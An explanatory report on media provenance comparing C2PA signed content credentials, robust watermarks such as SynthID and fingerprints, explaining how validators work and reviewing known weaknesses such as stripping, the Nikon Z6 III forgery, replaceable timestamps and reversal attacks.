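# Content credentials and robust watermarks: provenance with honest producers and with adversaries

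## Two kinds of provenance and the adversaries they face

The provenance of a photograph, video or sound recording is where it came from and how it changed afterwards. Digital files have long carried some of this information as plain metadata, such as the date and camera model, but anyone with an editing program can rewrite it. Two newer techniques are meant to be more reliable. In the first, a producer attaches a provenance record to the file and signs it cryptographically, so that later tampering can be detected. In the second, a producer (most often the operator of an AI image generator) very slightly alters the picture or sound itself to embed a hidden signal that software can find later.

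People often confuse the two. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), lists general confusion about the purpose and limits of such methods first among its findings. The techniques suit different situations. A newspaper that signs its photographs wants the signed record to stay attached, and its adversary is someone who wants to impersonate the newspaper. When a generator hides a watermark in a synthetic picture, the adversary may be the person who requested the picture, who has the file and wants the watermark to go undetected.

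Neither technique tests whether content is true. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) separates provenance, a file's history, from authenticity, which includes whether the content truthfully represents real events. According to *To Authenticity, and Beyond!* (Collomosse and Parsons, 2024), some human rights organisations report that most visual misinformation consists of unaltered pictures presented with a different story. A flawless record of origin would confirm that such a picture is a real photograph. The date in the record might contradict the caption and expose the deception, but only to a viewer who opens the record and compares the two.

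### The four tools

A hash is a short code that software computes from a file. Changing even one bit of the file changes the code, and nobody can feasibly build a second file with the same code. A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a secret key can compute for a given message, but that anyone with the matching public key can check. To make a tamper-evident record of a photograph, software hashes the photograph, writes the hash into a record with statements about the photograph, and signs the record. If someone then edits the photograph, its hash no longer matches the one in the record, and if someone edits the record, the signature check fails.

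The main standard for such records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body whose participants include Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. A record that follows the standard is called a content credential. Its statements and signature are stored inside the file in a data structure called a manifest. Software called a validator checks the signature, the hash, and whether the signer's certificate leads back to an issuer on its trust list, which names the issuers whose signatures it accepts.

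A robust watermark is an imperceptible signal in the content itself, designed to stay detectable after someone compresses, resizes or otherwise alters the content. An encoder adds the signal and a decoder checks for it. Google DeepMind's SynthID is a prominent example, and OpenAI now uses it in its images and audio. The signal has to be faint, which limits how much data it can hold. Collomosse and Parsons put the usual capacity for images at a few hundred bits at most, enough for an identifier but far too little for an editing history.

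A fingerprint is a short code computed from content and stored in a database so that software can match similar copies later. Unlike the hash in a credential, it is meant to tolerate small changes, so a resized copy should give the same code or nearly the same. Because fingerprinting adds nothing to the file, an attacker has nothing to remove. However, it recognises only content that somebody has already registered. Two different pictures can also share a code, so Young and colleagues recommend that a person review the matches.

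### Three promises

A provenance system might be designed so that nobody can forge its mark, so that nobody can remove it, or so that all the relevant content carries it. A system can achieve one of these goals while falling far short of the others.

Forgery means giving content a credential or watermark that misstates its origin. Signatures are meant to prevent this. C2PA assumes in its threat model that attackers have every public file and its manifest, can use signing software as ordinary customers, and can publish to a large audience, but do not hold the signers' secret keys. Such attackers cannot produce a signature in a newspaper's name. But they can try to steal a key or get a legitimate signing program to sign a false statement, and if either works, the resulting signature is mathematically valid. A signature shows which key signed a statement and that nobody has changed the statement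 since, but not whether the statement was true.

Golaszewski and colleagues identify two security claims in C2PA's specifications, that validators can detect tampering with a credential and that they can detect changes to the protected parts of the file. Their analysis of versions 2.2 to 2.4 found that the specifications achieve neither. One reason is that validators need not check whether an issuer has revoked a certificate, so an attacker with a compromised key can keep using it. They blame how the standard combines its cryptography, not the cryptography itself, so the flaw looks repairable. Until it is repaired, some deployed validators may not provide the protection against forgery that signatures make possible.

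C2PA states that its design for content credentials does not protect against the complete removal of manifests. The loss of a credential from a file, whether accidental or deliberate, is called stripping, and taking a screenshot is enough to cause it. A robust watermark is designed to address this weakness. Its signal is in the pixels or the sound, so it stays with them when the content is copied. An opponent therefore has to attempt removal in the stricter sense, which means altering the content so that a detector no longer finds the watermark.

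In their comparison of methods, Young and colleagues say that watermarks survive the routine processing of online platforms, but they do not claim that watermarks, or any combination of watermarks, credentials and fingerprints, resist deliberate removal. They expect the most capable attackers, such as those working for states, to defeat all three. California's AI Transparency Act calls for disclosures that are "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", to the extent technically feasible. Young and colleagues consider that goal out of reach.

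Watermarks are also weaker than credentials against forgery. Someone who works out how a watermarking scheme operates, or copies the pattern from one picture to another, can put an AI generator's mark on a real photograph. Collomosse and Parsons point out that robust watermarks lack the capacity to hold a signature that could prevent this.

Neither technique can guarantee that all relevant content carries a mark, because that depends on what producers choose to do. C2PA (2025) describes adoption of its standard as opt-in, and a generator's pictures carry a watermark only if whoever runs the generator applies one. Coverage is the share of a given kind of content that is marked when it is made. Survival is the share of marked content whose mark can still be read when it reaches a viewer. Their product is the share of content on which a viewer can find a mark. Suppose, with invented figures,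 that cameras and editing software sign 40% of news photographs and that half of those credentials reach viewers intact. Viewers then find a credential on 20% of the photographs. If platforms stopped stripping credentials, survival would rise to 100%, but viewers would still find none on the 60% of photographs that were never signed.

Low coverage also lets an adversary avoid watermarks instead of defeating them. Defeating a good watermark may take skill and some loss of quality, but a person who wants an unmarked synthetic picture can use a generator that never adds a mark. Fingerprints depend on coverage too. Software can compute one for any file, which is why Young and colleagues list them as "always available", but a fingerprint is useless without a matching entry in a database, so coverage depends on who has registered which files.

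### Two kinds of error

A checker makes a false positive when it reports a mark that is not there, and a false negative when it misses one that is there. Checking a credential involves comparing hashes exactly, so random noise rarely causes errors, and failures come from stolen keys, false statements or badly built validators. Watermark detection is statistical. The detector measures how strongly a file resembles marked content and applies a threshold, and moving the threshold to reduce one kind of error increases the other.

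Text shows how severe that trade-off can be, partly because text is harder to watermark than images or sound. OpenAI tested its text watermark in the European Union's 24 official languages, with the detector set to a 1% false-positive rate. Before OpenAI strengthened the signal for the weaker languages, the detector caught 69.0% of watermarked text in Spanish, the best case, and 42.2% in Romanian, the worst. At that false-positive rate, it would also wrongly flag 10,000 of every million unmarked texts.

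Errors about whether a picture has a watermark are easily confused with errors about its origin. If a detector finds no watermark in a synthetic picture that never had one, the detector is correct. Anyone who concludes from this that the picture was not made by AI is wrong, and no improvement in the detector would prevent that mistake.

### Four files and what a checker reports

A viewer with access to a checker might receive four image files. The service that OpenAI's *Content provenance* documents for developers is a convenient example of a checker, because it returns separate results for the credential and the watermark. It grades a manifest as trusted, valid, invalid or not present, and a SynthID watermark as detected or not detected.

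| File | Content credential | SynthID watermark |
|---|---|---|
| News photograph, signed, as published | Trusted, with the issuer's name | Not detected |
| The same photograph after a platform strips it | Not present | Not detected |
| Image from ChatGPT, saved directly | Trusted, issuer OpenAI | Detected |
| Image from an open-weight model that adds no mark | Not present | Not detected |

The service returns the most informative answer for the signed news photograph, assuming the signer's certificate comes from an issuer on the trust list. The viewer learns whose certificate was used to sign the record and that the protected parts of the file have not changed since signing. The overall credential outcome is still "not detected", which a viewer could mistake for a failed check, because that field covers only AI-generation credentials issued by OpenAI. The viewer does not learn whether someone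 staged the scene, what lay outside the frame, or whether the caption is honest. Their judgment of those matters depends on how far they trust the signer, as Young and colleagues say of validated provenance generally.

Now suppose a social media platform makes a smaller copy of the photograph for its feed and drops the manifest. C2PA says platforms commonly change a file's resolution or quality without adding a manifest that declares the change. This can happen without any adversary. Keeping the old manifest on the new copy would have been worse for the newspaper, because the hash would no longer match and the checker would return "invalid". Without the manifest, the viewer loses everything the credential established and cannot tell that there was one. If the newspaper has stored a copy of the credential, a watermark or a fingerprint can be used to find it. The watermark has to be in the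 photograph before it circulates, but the newspaper can compute a fingerprint from its original and register it even afterwards.

The ChatGPT image starts with both marks. After going through the platform in the same way, its credential is probably gone but its watermark probably remains, so the checker returns "not present" for the credential and "detected" for the watermark. The viewer can then conclude that an OpenAI tool likely processed the image. OpenAI says the signal does not show whether its tools generated the picture or edited one that a user uploaded, and it does not identify the user. The fields for the model and the time of generation can also be empty.

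The answer also depends on which checker the viewer opens. Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* describes a public detector that covers watermarks from Google and from partners including OpenAI, while the SynthID check in Google's Gemini app recognises only content from Google's own tools. The app would therefore correctly find no Google watermark in the ChatGPT image. On its help page *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, Google says that if the app detects no SynthID watermark, Google AI did not create or edit the image. But Google also says on that page that a watermark may escape detection after many alterations. If so, the first statement is too strong, because the app may find no watermark in a Google image that someone has altered heavily.

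The last file comes from an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and run. Whoever runs it controls the whole process and can leave out any marking step. The checker correctly finds no manifest and no watermark, but it gave the same result for the stripped news photograph, so this result alone cannot distinguish a real photograph from a fabrication. OpenAI advises users to treat "not detected" as an absence of detected evidence, not as proof that a person made the content. To learn more from the result, the viewer would need to know how often genuine and fabricated news photographs arrive without a mark, which the file cannot show.

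## How signed content credentials work

A news photograph usually gets its content credential in stages. The camera writes a manifest when someone takes the picture, and an editing program adds another when someone changes it. Version 2.3 of C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials* (December 2025), sets out the procedure in detail. C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identity synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026), a guide based on the current version, 2.4, describes the same basic structure.

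### From the shutter to a signed file

Suppose a photojournalist takes a picture of a protest with a phone that supports the standard. Software on the phone starts by writing assertions, which are labelled statements about the file. An assertion might give the camera model, hold a thumbnail or record what happened to the picture. C2PA defines 20 standard kinds and lets others add their own, but only two are compulsory. One lists actions, and its first entry must be "created", for a new file, or "opened", for a file that already existed. The other is the hard binding, which uses a hash to tie the manifest to this file. An AI image generator does the same, except that its "created" entry must include a code for media made with generative AI.

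The signature will cover all the assertions, but the signer does not take responsibility for all of them. The software sorts them into "created" assertions, which are the signer's own statements, and "gathered" assertions, which come from elsewhere, such as a caption that the photographer typed. For example, C2PA does not attribute GPS coordinates to the signer if they appear only in the photograph's ordinary metadata, even when the hash covers them. But if the software copies them into a created assertion, the signer is asserting that they are correct. Many viewers will not know about this distinction.

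The hard binding requires a hash of the file, but the manifest containing that hash will be stored in the same file, so the hash can't cover the whole file. The software therefore leaves the manifest out of the hash and records the start and length of the skipped section, called an exclusion range. For JPEG, PNG and similar formats, C2PA prefers a variant that hashes the file's named internal blocks instead of byte ranges, but the manifest must still be left out.

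The software then assembles the claim, a short document that lists every assertion together with its hash, and signs it. Write *H* for the hash function and *a*₁ to *a*ₙ for the assertions, where *a*₁ is the hard binding:

- *a*₁ contains *h* = *H*(protected bytes of the file)
- the claim *C* contains *H*(*a*₁), *H*(*a*₂), …, *H*(*a*ₙ)
- the signature is *s* = Sign(*k*, *C*), where *k* is the secret key

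This arrangement lets one signature protect everything. If someone alters a protected byte, the file no longer matches *h*. They could replace *h* with the new value, but that changes *a*₁, so *a*₁ no longer matches the claim. They could update the claim too, but then *s* no longer verifies, and only someone with *k* can compute a new one.

The signature comes with a certificate, in which an issuer states that a public key belongs to a named holder. Secure websites use the same kind of certificate. In C2PA the holder is normally a device or program, not a person. C2PA introduced a trust list in version 2.0, in January 2024, which covers certificates for hardware and software. The signature on the protest photograph therefore identifies a camera product. C2PA recommends using an extension, such as the identity assertion from the Creator Assertions Working Group, to name a photographer or organisation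 verifiably.

Certificates expire, so a validator checking an old photograph needs evidence that the signature predates the expiry. The phone can send a hash of the signature to a time-stamping authority, an outside service that signs the hash together with the current time. Without this timestamp in the manifest, the manifest stops being valid when the certificate expires or the issuer revokes it. An offline phone can get the timestamp later if the certificate has not expired. C2PA also recommends storing the issuer's confirmation that it had not revoked the certificate.

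This kind of timestamp proves only that the signature existed by a certain moment. If the photojournalist's phone doesn't get a connection until the next morning, the timestamp will be hours later than the protest. The time of capture is a separate assertion, which comes from the phone.

Finally, the software embeds the manifest. In a JPEG, the manifest comes before the image data, so a longer manifest pushes everything after it further down the file. The software therefore first inserts a draft with a blank signature and spare room, for which C2PA suggests 25 kilobytes. It then fills in the position of the gap, the hashes and the signature. If the signature is too big for the space, the software starts again with more room. If a format cannot hold a manifest, the software can store it in a separate file.

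### The editor's manifest

The photojournalist now opens the picture in an editing program and crops it. Before changing anything, the program validates the phone's manifest and records the result in an ingredient assertion. An ingredient is an earlier file that went into the new one. The program's own manifest first lists the action "opened", which cites the phone's photograph as the parent, and then the crop. The program hashes the cropped picture, signs a new claim under its own certificate and stores both manifests in the file.

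The editor's manifest is now the active one, and it is the only one whose hard binding a validator can test. A validator can still check the signature on the phone's manifest, but it cannot check the phone's hash because the cropped file no longer contains the original photograph. The viewer has to rely on the editing program's record that the hash matched when the program opened the file, so trust in the picture's early history is no stronger than trust in that program.

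The history can also have gaps, for example if someone crops the photograph in a program that doesn't support the standard and then opens it in one that does. C2PA treats the next signer as implicitly attesting to that crop, although no entry describes it. For a generative edit, such as when the photojournalist extends the sky with an AI tool, the program must record a code for AI-generated or AI-modified content. C2PA also provides a way to record which region of the picture the tool changed.

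### What a validator checks

A validator reads the active manifest and uses the public key in the signer's certificate to check the signature on the claim. It then follows the certificate chain, in which each certificate is signed by its issuer. The chain must lead to an issuer on the trust list. C2PA maintains its own trust list rather than using the one for web browsers, and keeps a separate list for time-stamping authorities. The validator also recomputes the hash of each assertion and compares it with the one in the claim, then recomputes the hash of the protected bytes and compares it with the one in the hard binding.

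C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) distinguishes two successful results. "Valid" means the credential is intact and matches the file, but the signer may not be on the trust list. "Trusted" means the signer is also on the list. The difference matters because anyone can set up their own issuer and put any name on a certificate.

The table shows how several kinds of change affect the phone's original, uncropped photograph. Unless otherwise noted, the signer's certificate comes from a listed issuer and the program making the change leaves the old manifest in place.

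| Change after signing | Signature on the claim | Hash of the file | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Passes | Matches | Trusted |
| One pixel altered | Passes | Does not match | Invalid |
| File recompressed | Passes | Does not match | Invalid |
| Manifest deleted | None to check | None to compare | No content credential found |
| Picture altered, then signed again under an unlisted issuer | Passes | Matches | Valid |

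The altered pixel and the recompression give the same result because the hash doesn't measure how much changed. An "invalid" result therefore doesn't distinguish recompression, which rewrites most of the image data but leaves the picture looking almost the same, from an edit that adds a weapon to a protester's hand. In the open-source c2pa library, documented in Docs.rs' *c2pa 0.80.2*, "invalid" can also mean that the manifest is too damaged to read. A program that supports the standard can avoid an invalid result after recompression by signing a new manifest for the copy, with the original as its parent.

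According to C2PA, "No Content Credentials found" on a file without a manifest means that either no conforming tool made the file or the credential was lost in handling.

### What the hash leaves out

Exclusion ranges are needed so that the hash can skip the manifest, but privacy is a reason to skip other data too. Photographs often carry metadata such as the place, the time and the camera settings. If the hash covers the location and the photojournalist later deletes it to protect a witness, the hash no longer matches and the credential becomes invalid. Putting the location in an exclusion range lets the photojournalist delete it and keep the credential valid.

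Version 2.2, from May 2025, allowed the byte-range form of hard binding to leave out these conventional metadata sections. The exclusions remain in the current version, and Google's code for version 2.4 has a field for them. As a result, anyone can change the excluded metadata without causing a mismatch. C2PA therefore recommends that software include metadata in the hash where possible and copy any values the signer can vouch for into a signed assertion. It also prefers a single exclusion range, because an attacker might insert something into any gap.

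C2PA also protects privacy by allowing redaction of information inside a manifest. When a signed photograph becomes an ingredient in a new file, the editing program can delete an assertion from the old manifest, such as one that gives the location. The old claim contains only the assertion's hash, so deleting the assertion does not alter the claim, and the old signature still verifies. The new claim must list what the program removed. Viewers can see what kind of assertion is missing, but not what it contained. The program must not redact the list of actions or the hard binding, because without them nobody could follow the picture's history or check its integrity.

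C2PA gives the example of a human rights organisation that receives footage of police violence and removes information about the person who filmed it before sharing the footage. Redaction suits that case better than an exclusion range, because the credential records that something was removed. This protection depends on the product people use, and World Privacy Forum warns that an implementation could override some of C2PA's privacy guidance and mechanisms.

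### Conformance and assurance levels

A signature is only as reliable as the protection of its key and the data that the signing program receives. In June 2025, C2PA opened a conformance program to assess products on these points. It covers the tools that create credentials, the validators that check them, and the authorities that issue certificates.

To get a product on the public list of conforming products, a company signs a legal agreement and submits evidence. The list held 54 products in May 2026. For a tool that creates credentials, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program*, the company has to describe the product's security architecture, including how it generates and stores keys and how it guards against misconfiguration and abuse. Companies can also skip the program and assert that their products meet the specification. Their credentials may be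 sound, but a validator may report them only as "valid", not as "trusted".

The C2PA Conformance Program has two assurance levels. *How to Submit to the C2PA Conformance Program*, a guide from the certificate vendor SSL.com, describes Level 1 as more flexible and Level 2 as stricter, with controls that depend on protected hardware. When issuing a certificate, the certificate authority reviews the product's design and evidence about its security, then writes the level into the certificate. The level therefore partly reflects the product's state at that time, and it would stay the same if an attacker compromised the device a week later.

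A viewer may never see the level, because the results in C2PA's deployment guidance distinguish signers on the trust list from others but do not distinguish Level 1 from Level 2. A court or news agency that wants to know the level would have to look inside the certificate.

A conformance test also cannot fix a fault in the specification, since a product can implement a bad rule perfectly. Golaszewski and colleagues found such faults in C2PA. They call it a promising idea but advise against relying on it yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence.

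### Where the signing key is kept

The case for protected hardware is that the owner of an ordinary PC can control every program on it. An adversarial owner can search the signing program's memory for the key, or swap the picture just before the program hashes it. The program's maker can make these attacks harder but cannot easily prevent them, since the attacker controls the whole machine and has as much time as they like. A signature made on such a PC is good evidence only if the viewer also trusts the owner.

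When files are signed in a data centre, the user sends a request and gets back a signed file, with no physical access to the signing machine. The operator can keep the key in a hardware security module, a device that computes signatures without releasing the key. An AI company that signs a picture it generated knows where the picture came from, but a service that signs uploaded files knows only what it received and what it did next. The viewer has to trust the operator, and a single break-in could let an attacker sign a very large number of files.

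Owners have physical access to their phones, as they do to their PCs, but a separate security chip can keep the signing key out of their reach. Google (2025) built the Pixel 10 this way, using its Titan M2 security chip and Tensor G5 processor. The camera app adds a content credential to every photo it takes, and Google reports that the app achieved Assurance Level 2, the highest that C2PA has defined.

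The security chip generates and stores the signing keys. According to *Pixel 10 fights AI fakes with new Android photo verification tech*, a forum post that lists the phone's protections, Google's certificate authorities also check that the hardware and the app requesting a certificate are genuine. Without this check, called attestation, a fake camera app could have the chip sign any picture, even if the key itself were perfectly protected.

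If a certificate identified the phone, anyone who collected the phone's photographs could link them to each other and perhaps to the owner. The Pixel therefore uses each signing key for only one picture, and Security Affairs' *Google Pixel 10 adds C2PA to camera and Photos* reports that the attestation is also anonymous. The credential on the photojournalist's picture could show that the camera app on a genuine Pixel signed it, but not which Pixel or who was holding the phone.

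The Pixel can also create trusted timestamps offline, using a secure clock in the phone, so the photojournalist's picture gets its timestamp at the protest and not the next morning. But the time no longer comes from a separate service, so an attacker who defeated the phone's security might be able to falsify both the picture and its date.

These protections make the Pixel's signature much better evidence of what happened between the camera app and the signature than one from an ordinary PC, but they do not cover what was in front of the lens.

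### What a valid credential proves

If the signing key is secure and the validator works properly, a "trusted" result proves that the holder of a certificate from a listed issuer signed the claim, and that nobody has since changed the protected bytes of the file or the assertions in the active manifest. A trusted timestamp also proves that the signature existed by that time. A merely "valid" result gives the same assurance that the bytes are unchanged, but possibly no listed issuer has verified the name on the certificate.

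Neither result proves that the assertions are true. An editing program might record that the user cropped the protest photograph but not that the user also painted out a police officer. The hash would match the doctored picture, because the program computed it after the change, and the validator would report "trusted". Version 2.3 recommends that a manifest state whether its list of actions is complete, but that statement is also an assertion, and a program that omits an edit can still sign a statement that the list is complete.

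## How credentials are stripped, forged or made to mislead

Anyone with a copy of the file can delete the credential from the photojournalist's protest picture. An attacker can replace it with a false one by using a signing program or device that does not check its inputs, but signing in the newspaper's name requires a stolen key or a flaw in a device that holds one. An attacker with only ordinary AI editing software can also produce a misleading credential in which every statement is true.

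### Stripping

In the example in C2PA's list of threats, someone downloads a signed picture from a social media site, deletes the manifest and posts the picture again. A validator then has nothing to check. If the attacker deletes only one assertion, such as the one that records an AI edit, a validator detects the loss because the signed claim still lists the assertion's hash. Moving a manifest from a genuine photograph to a fake one also fails, because the hard binding does not match the new file.

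C2PA classifies this as a loss of availability, since the record is missing but nobody has falsified it. It suggests keeping copies of manifests in online repositories, though it warns that these can create their own security and privacy problems.

Stripping a credential removes a newspaper's evidence of origin or a synthetic picture's AI disclosure. In both cases the viewer learns only that the file has no credential, which Young and colleagues expect to be true of most files until C2PA is more widespread. An attacker who wants a credential that supports a lie has to re-sign the file by attaching a new manifest with different statements.

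### Signers that do not check their inputs

Anyone can re-sign a file with a certificate they made themselves, but validators should report the result as "valid", not "trusted". To get a "trusted" result, an attacker needs a signer whose certificate comes from an issuer on a trust list. The easiest way to get that result is to give an honest signer a misleading input.

In the simplest case, which C2PA describes, someone photographs a picture on a high-definition television. The camera correctly records and signs what came through its lens, and the device information and time of capture are accurate, but the viewer wrongly concludes that the event took place in front of the camera. The Pixel's protections for its key and camera app would not prevent this, because both are working as intended.

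Some manufacturers try to detect when a camera is photographing a screen. Sony's Camera Authenticity Solution, which requires a licence costing $24.99 a year, records information at the moment of capture to help show that the subject was three-dimensional and not a flat image on a display. As of December 2026, it works for still pictures but not for video. It should make it harder to pass off a photographed screen as a real scene, but an attacker can still stage a scene with real people and objects. Sony states that its reports do not verify whether claims about what a photo shows are true.

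An attacker with more technical skill could inject data between the lens and the camera's processor, so that the camera signs a picture it never took. C2PA's threat model includes this attack. A depth check would help only if the attacker could not also fake the depth data.

Editing programs may have no record of where their material came from. Young and colleagues point out that if someone copies AI-generated pixels and pastes them into another picture, the new credential may not record the use of AI. A signer can also add credentials to old files, but the account of their origin is then only as reliable as whoever supplied it.

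Attackers may also try to insert assertions that the signer never meant to make. C2PA gives the example of a camera maker whose product signs only information about the hardware and the capture. If an attacker could add an assertion naming a photographer, viewers might assume that the manufacturer had checked the name. C2PA advises signing software to reject any type of assertion that is not on an approved list. This helps against unexpected assertions, but not against expected ones with false values. C2PA says signing services can check values to help detect abuse, but it does not intend those checks to increase public confidence in the data.

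### Signing in another's name

An attacker with a stolen key can sign any file as the key's owner, though not as anyone else. According to C2PA, this can continue until the issuer revokes the certificate and notice of the revocation reaches the attacker's targets. Some certificates cannot be revoked. If the key for one of these is stolen, C2PA may have to remove the issuer from the trust list, which would also invalidate the credentials of the issuer's honest customers.

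Security hardware in a PC can stop an attacker from copying a signing key off the machine, but Young and colleagues say there is very little protection against an unauthorised program using the key on that machine. They also describe an attacker who uses a certificate stolen from somebody's device to sign a false claim that a camera took an AI image. A good validator can reject the image if someone has reported the theft. Otherwise, even a validator that is working correctly may display the false claim.

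An attacker could also trick an issuer into granting a new certificate, perhaps in a name that resembles the newspaper's. If nobody catches this, viewers may not notice the difference.

### The Nikon Z6 III

The best-documented forgery using a flawed device involved the Nikon Z6 III, a camera that Nikon had promoted to news organisations. On 27 August 2025 Nikon released firmware that made the camera the first Nikon product to support the company's Authenticity Service. Photographers registered with Nikon's cloud service and applied for a certificate, which the camera used to sign content credentials.

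About a week later, Adam Horshack, a photographer, found that the camera would sign pictures it had not taken. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) reported the flaw on 4 September. In multiple exposure mode, which combines several pictures into one, the camera accepted a picture without credentials from another Z6 III and signed the combined result. Horshack did not have to steal a key, because the camera applied its genuine certificate without checking where the picture came from.

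Horshack's first demonstration used a photograph of a screenshot, which by itself was not much worse than pointing the signing camera at a screen. But he then made the camera sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner, as Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users that all C2PA certificates* describes. The camera signed an exact digital copy of image data that had never passed through a lens. Such a copy need not have the reflections or visible pixel grid that can appear in photographs of screens. The signed picture did have an odd tint, which Horshack attributed to his unfinished colour conversion.

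Nikon suspended the service, so photographers could not install new certificates. Cameras that already had a certificate could keep signing until their owners synchronised them with Nikon's cloud, which removed it. An attacker could therefore keep signing by not synchronising the camera.

Nikon then told registered users by email that it would invalidate every certificate issued between the launch and the suspension, and that the credentials on their pictures "cannot be used as proof of provenance". Honest photographers therefore lost their credentials along with anyone who had exploited the flaw. C2PA allows revocation of only the signatures from a certain period, but that would not have helped much here, because the flaw seems to have been present since the service launched.

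September 2025 is a better date for when the revocation took effect than November 2025, the date Golaszewski and colleagues give. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), published on 22 September, places Nikon's email late in the previous week and reports that Horshack's pictures already failed validation when someone forced the software to check for revocation. September also fits the statement by Golaszewski and colleagues, in a paper dated 23 April 2026, that a validator still accepted the AI picture more than six months after the revocation.

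The revocation had little effect on validators. C2PA's software could check whether an issuer had revoked a certificate, but the available tools did not do so by default. Horshack asked the developers of c2patool, an open-source validator, to change the default. heise online's *Photo news* reported that other checking sites still accepted the falsified pictures. Golaszewski and colleagues tested Horshack's AI picture on two validators that C2PA lists as conforming. Adobe's Inspect reported the signature as valid and Verifieddit reported it as invalid, but neither mentioned the revocation.

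Horshack thought Nikon had done everything it could once it knew about the flaw. Nikon was responsible for the error in its camera, but it could not control whether other companies' validators checked for revoked certificates. The Authenticity Service was still disabled on 25 August 2026, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more, Nikon Imaging Cloud will be enhanced* (2026).

### An independent analysis of the standard

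The validators followed C2PA's rules, which are a main target of the analysis that Golaszewski and colleagues published in April 2026. The team came from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC), the US National Security Agency and Hacker Factor, the company of forensics specialist Neal Krawetz, who has evaluated C2PA since 2021.

They examined version 2.2 of the specification, ran sample files through several public validators, tested Google's Pixel 10, and carried out what they describe as the first formal-methods analysis of C2PA's protocols. In such an analysis, researchers write a protocol as a precise exchange of messages and use software to work out what an attacker could do by intercepting, replacing or replaying them. They can then ask which facts the signer and the validator must agree on whenever validation succeeds.

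Besides C2PA's own two goals, detecting tampering with the credential and with the protected parts of the file, they judged it against three that they consider essential for any such system:

- **Timestamp agreement:** the signer and the validator agree on the timestamp.
- **Validator consistency:** conforming validators with the same specification version and trust lists reach the same result.
- **Strong file integrity:** validators detect a change to any bit of the file, including ordinary metadata.

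The team concluded that C2PA achieves none of the five goals. For C2PA's own two goals, this conclusion depends heavily on the attacker having a compromised key. In an abstract for a February 2026 talk, Golaszewski and colleagues said the formal models showed strong agreement between signers and validators on a credential's assertions, and that C2PA makes tampering with those assertions evident. An attacker therefore needs a key to change the signed assertions undetected. A compromised key lets the attacker sign anything, and validators that do not check for revocation may keep accepting those signatures after the issuer has discovered the compromise.

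C2PA made the revocation check optional for privacy reasons. Its specifications allow only the Online Certificate Status Protocol, in which a validator asks an online service about a certificate. The service may learn which certificate someone is checking, which is especially revealing if a phone uses a new certificate for every picture. Golaszewski and colleagues argue that C2PA should allow revocation lists, because a validator could download a whole list and search it privately. Their argument seems persuasive, although a list covering one certificate per photograph could become large.

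A signer can also store the issuer's confirmation that a certificate was good at the time of signing. This would not have helped in the Nikon case, because the camera signed the false pictures before Nikon revoked its certificates.

#### Replaceable dates

A trusted timestamp covers the signature, but the signed data does not refer to the timestamp. An attacker can therefore remove the timestamp and obtain a new one for the same signature. Golaszewski and colleagues did this with a test image, and the Content Authenticity Initiative's Verify site displayed the altered date without warning that it might not be the original.

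C2PA also lists this attack as a threat. In its example, a person makes a statement on video shortly before an important event. An attacker replaces the video's timestamp with one from after the event, so the person appears to have known about it when they spoke. An honest time-stamping authority signs only the current time, so the attacker can use one to make a file look newer but not older. A timestamp is therefore good evidence that the signature existed by the stated time, but the signature may be much older.

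C2PA suggests adding another signature that covers the original timestamp, or uploading the content to a service that records the date. Golaszewski and colleagues propose putting timestamped evidence inside the signed assertions. Any of these measures could make replacement detectable, but C2PA's suggestions are only guidance, so viewers cannot assume a signer has followed them.

#### Altered locations

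The Pixel 10 Pro placed photographs' GPS coordinates in an exclusion range, which the file's hash skips. Researchers changed the coordinates in one photograph. Proofmode Verify, a conforming validator, did not detect the change and displayed the false location.

Under C2PA's rules, the signer had not vouched for those coordinates, but that is little help to someone who sees a location displayed beside a validated credential. Young and colleagues describe a similar attack on a photograph's date and recommend that validators leave unsigned metadata out of the results they show the public.

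Golaszewski and colleagues want C2PA to protect the whole file, and suggest additional signatures so that people could still delete sensitive details such as a witness's location. C2PA already lets people redact an assertion, but the old claim still contains a hash of the deleted information. C2PA warns that an attacker could recover this information by hashing possible values until one matches. This could be practical if there are only a few plausible locations.

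#### Contradictory and expired results

Besides the Nikon picture, the researchers found other files that one validator marked valid and another invalid. Tools also gave conflicting results on whether a picture was AI-generated. The researchers attribute these conflicts to missing information, such as the specification version, and to rules that let validators ignore malformed fields. C2PA's conformance program did not prevent the conflicts, because it sets no security requirements for validators and does not examine their source code.

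A credential can also stop validating even if nobody has changed the file. In the researchers' example, a picture from a pilot program run by Arizona's Secretary of State passed in January 2025 but failed a year later on both the Content Authenticity Initiative's Verify site and Adobe's Inspect. They attribute such failures partly to expired certificates. US law requires election officials to keep certain records for 22 months, so a credential that lasts a year doesn't last long enough for those records.

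C2PA says validators can check manifests indefinitely, even after the signer's certificate has expired. This relies on trusted timestamps, which are optional. Organisations that archive signed files therefore need to test whether the credentials will still validate after the certificates expire.

#### What versions 2.3 and 2.4 changed

Golaszewski and colleagues say version 2.3 of the C2PA specification and the Pixel 10 Pro adopted some of their suggestions. C2PA says version 2.3 updated how it validates data and detects tampering, and extended credentials to live video and more file types. Device makers using version 2.3 can also obtain certificates that reflect how secure the signing environment is, which Young and colleagues welcome. These certificates could help validators distinguish a protected phone from an ordinary PC, provided they show viewers the difference.

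According to Golaszewski and colleagues, version 2.4 of the C2PA specification, from April 2026, addressed none of their remaining concerns. They still want C2PA to make revocation checks mandatory, bind timestamps securely, protect the whole file and require independent security audits of certified products.

### Reversal attacks

Even if C2PA made all those changes, an accurate credential could still discredit a real photograph. Young and colleagues call this a reversal attack. Suppose an official wants people to dismiss the protest picture as fake. The official opens it in an AI editing tool and changes a small patch of sky. The tool correctly records that it used AI to modify part of the picture, and signs the new file. If a platform then labels the picture "AI-generated or modified", many viewers may conclude that the protest never happened.

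A short label can mislead even when nobody has forged a signature or made a false statement, because the same label can describe both a trivial edit to a real scene and a wholly invented scene. A watermark can mislead in the same way if the checker reports only that an AI tool processed the picture.

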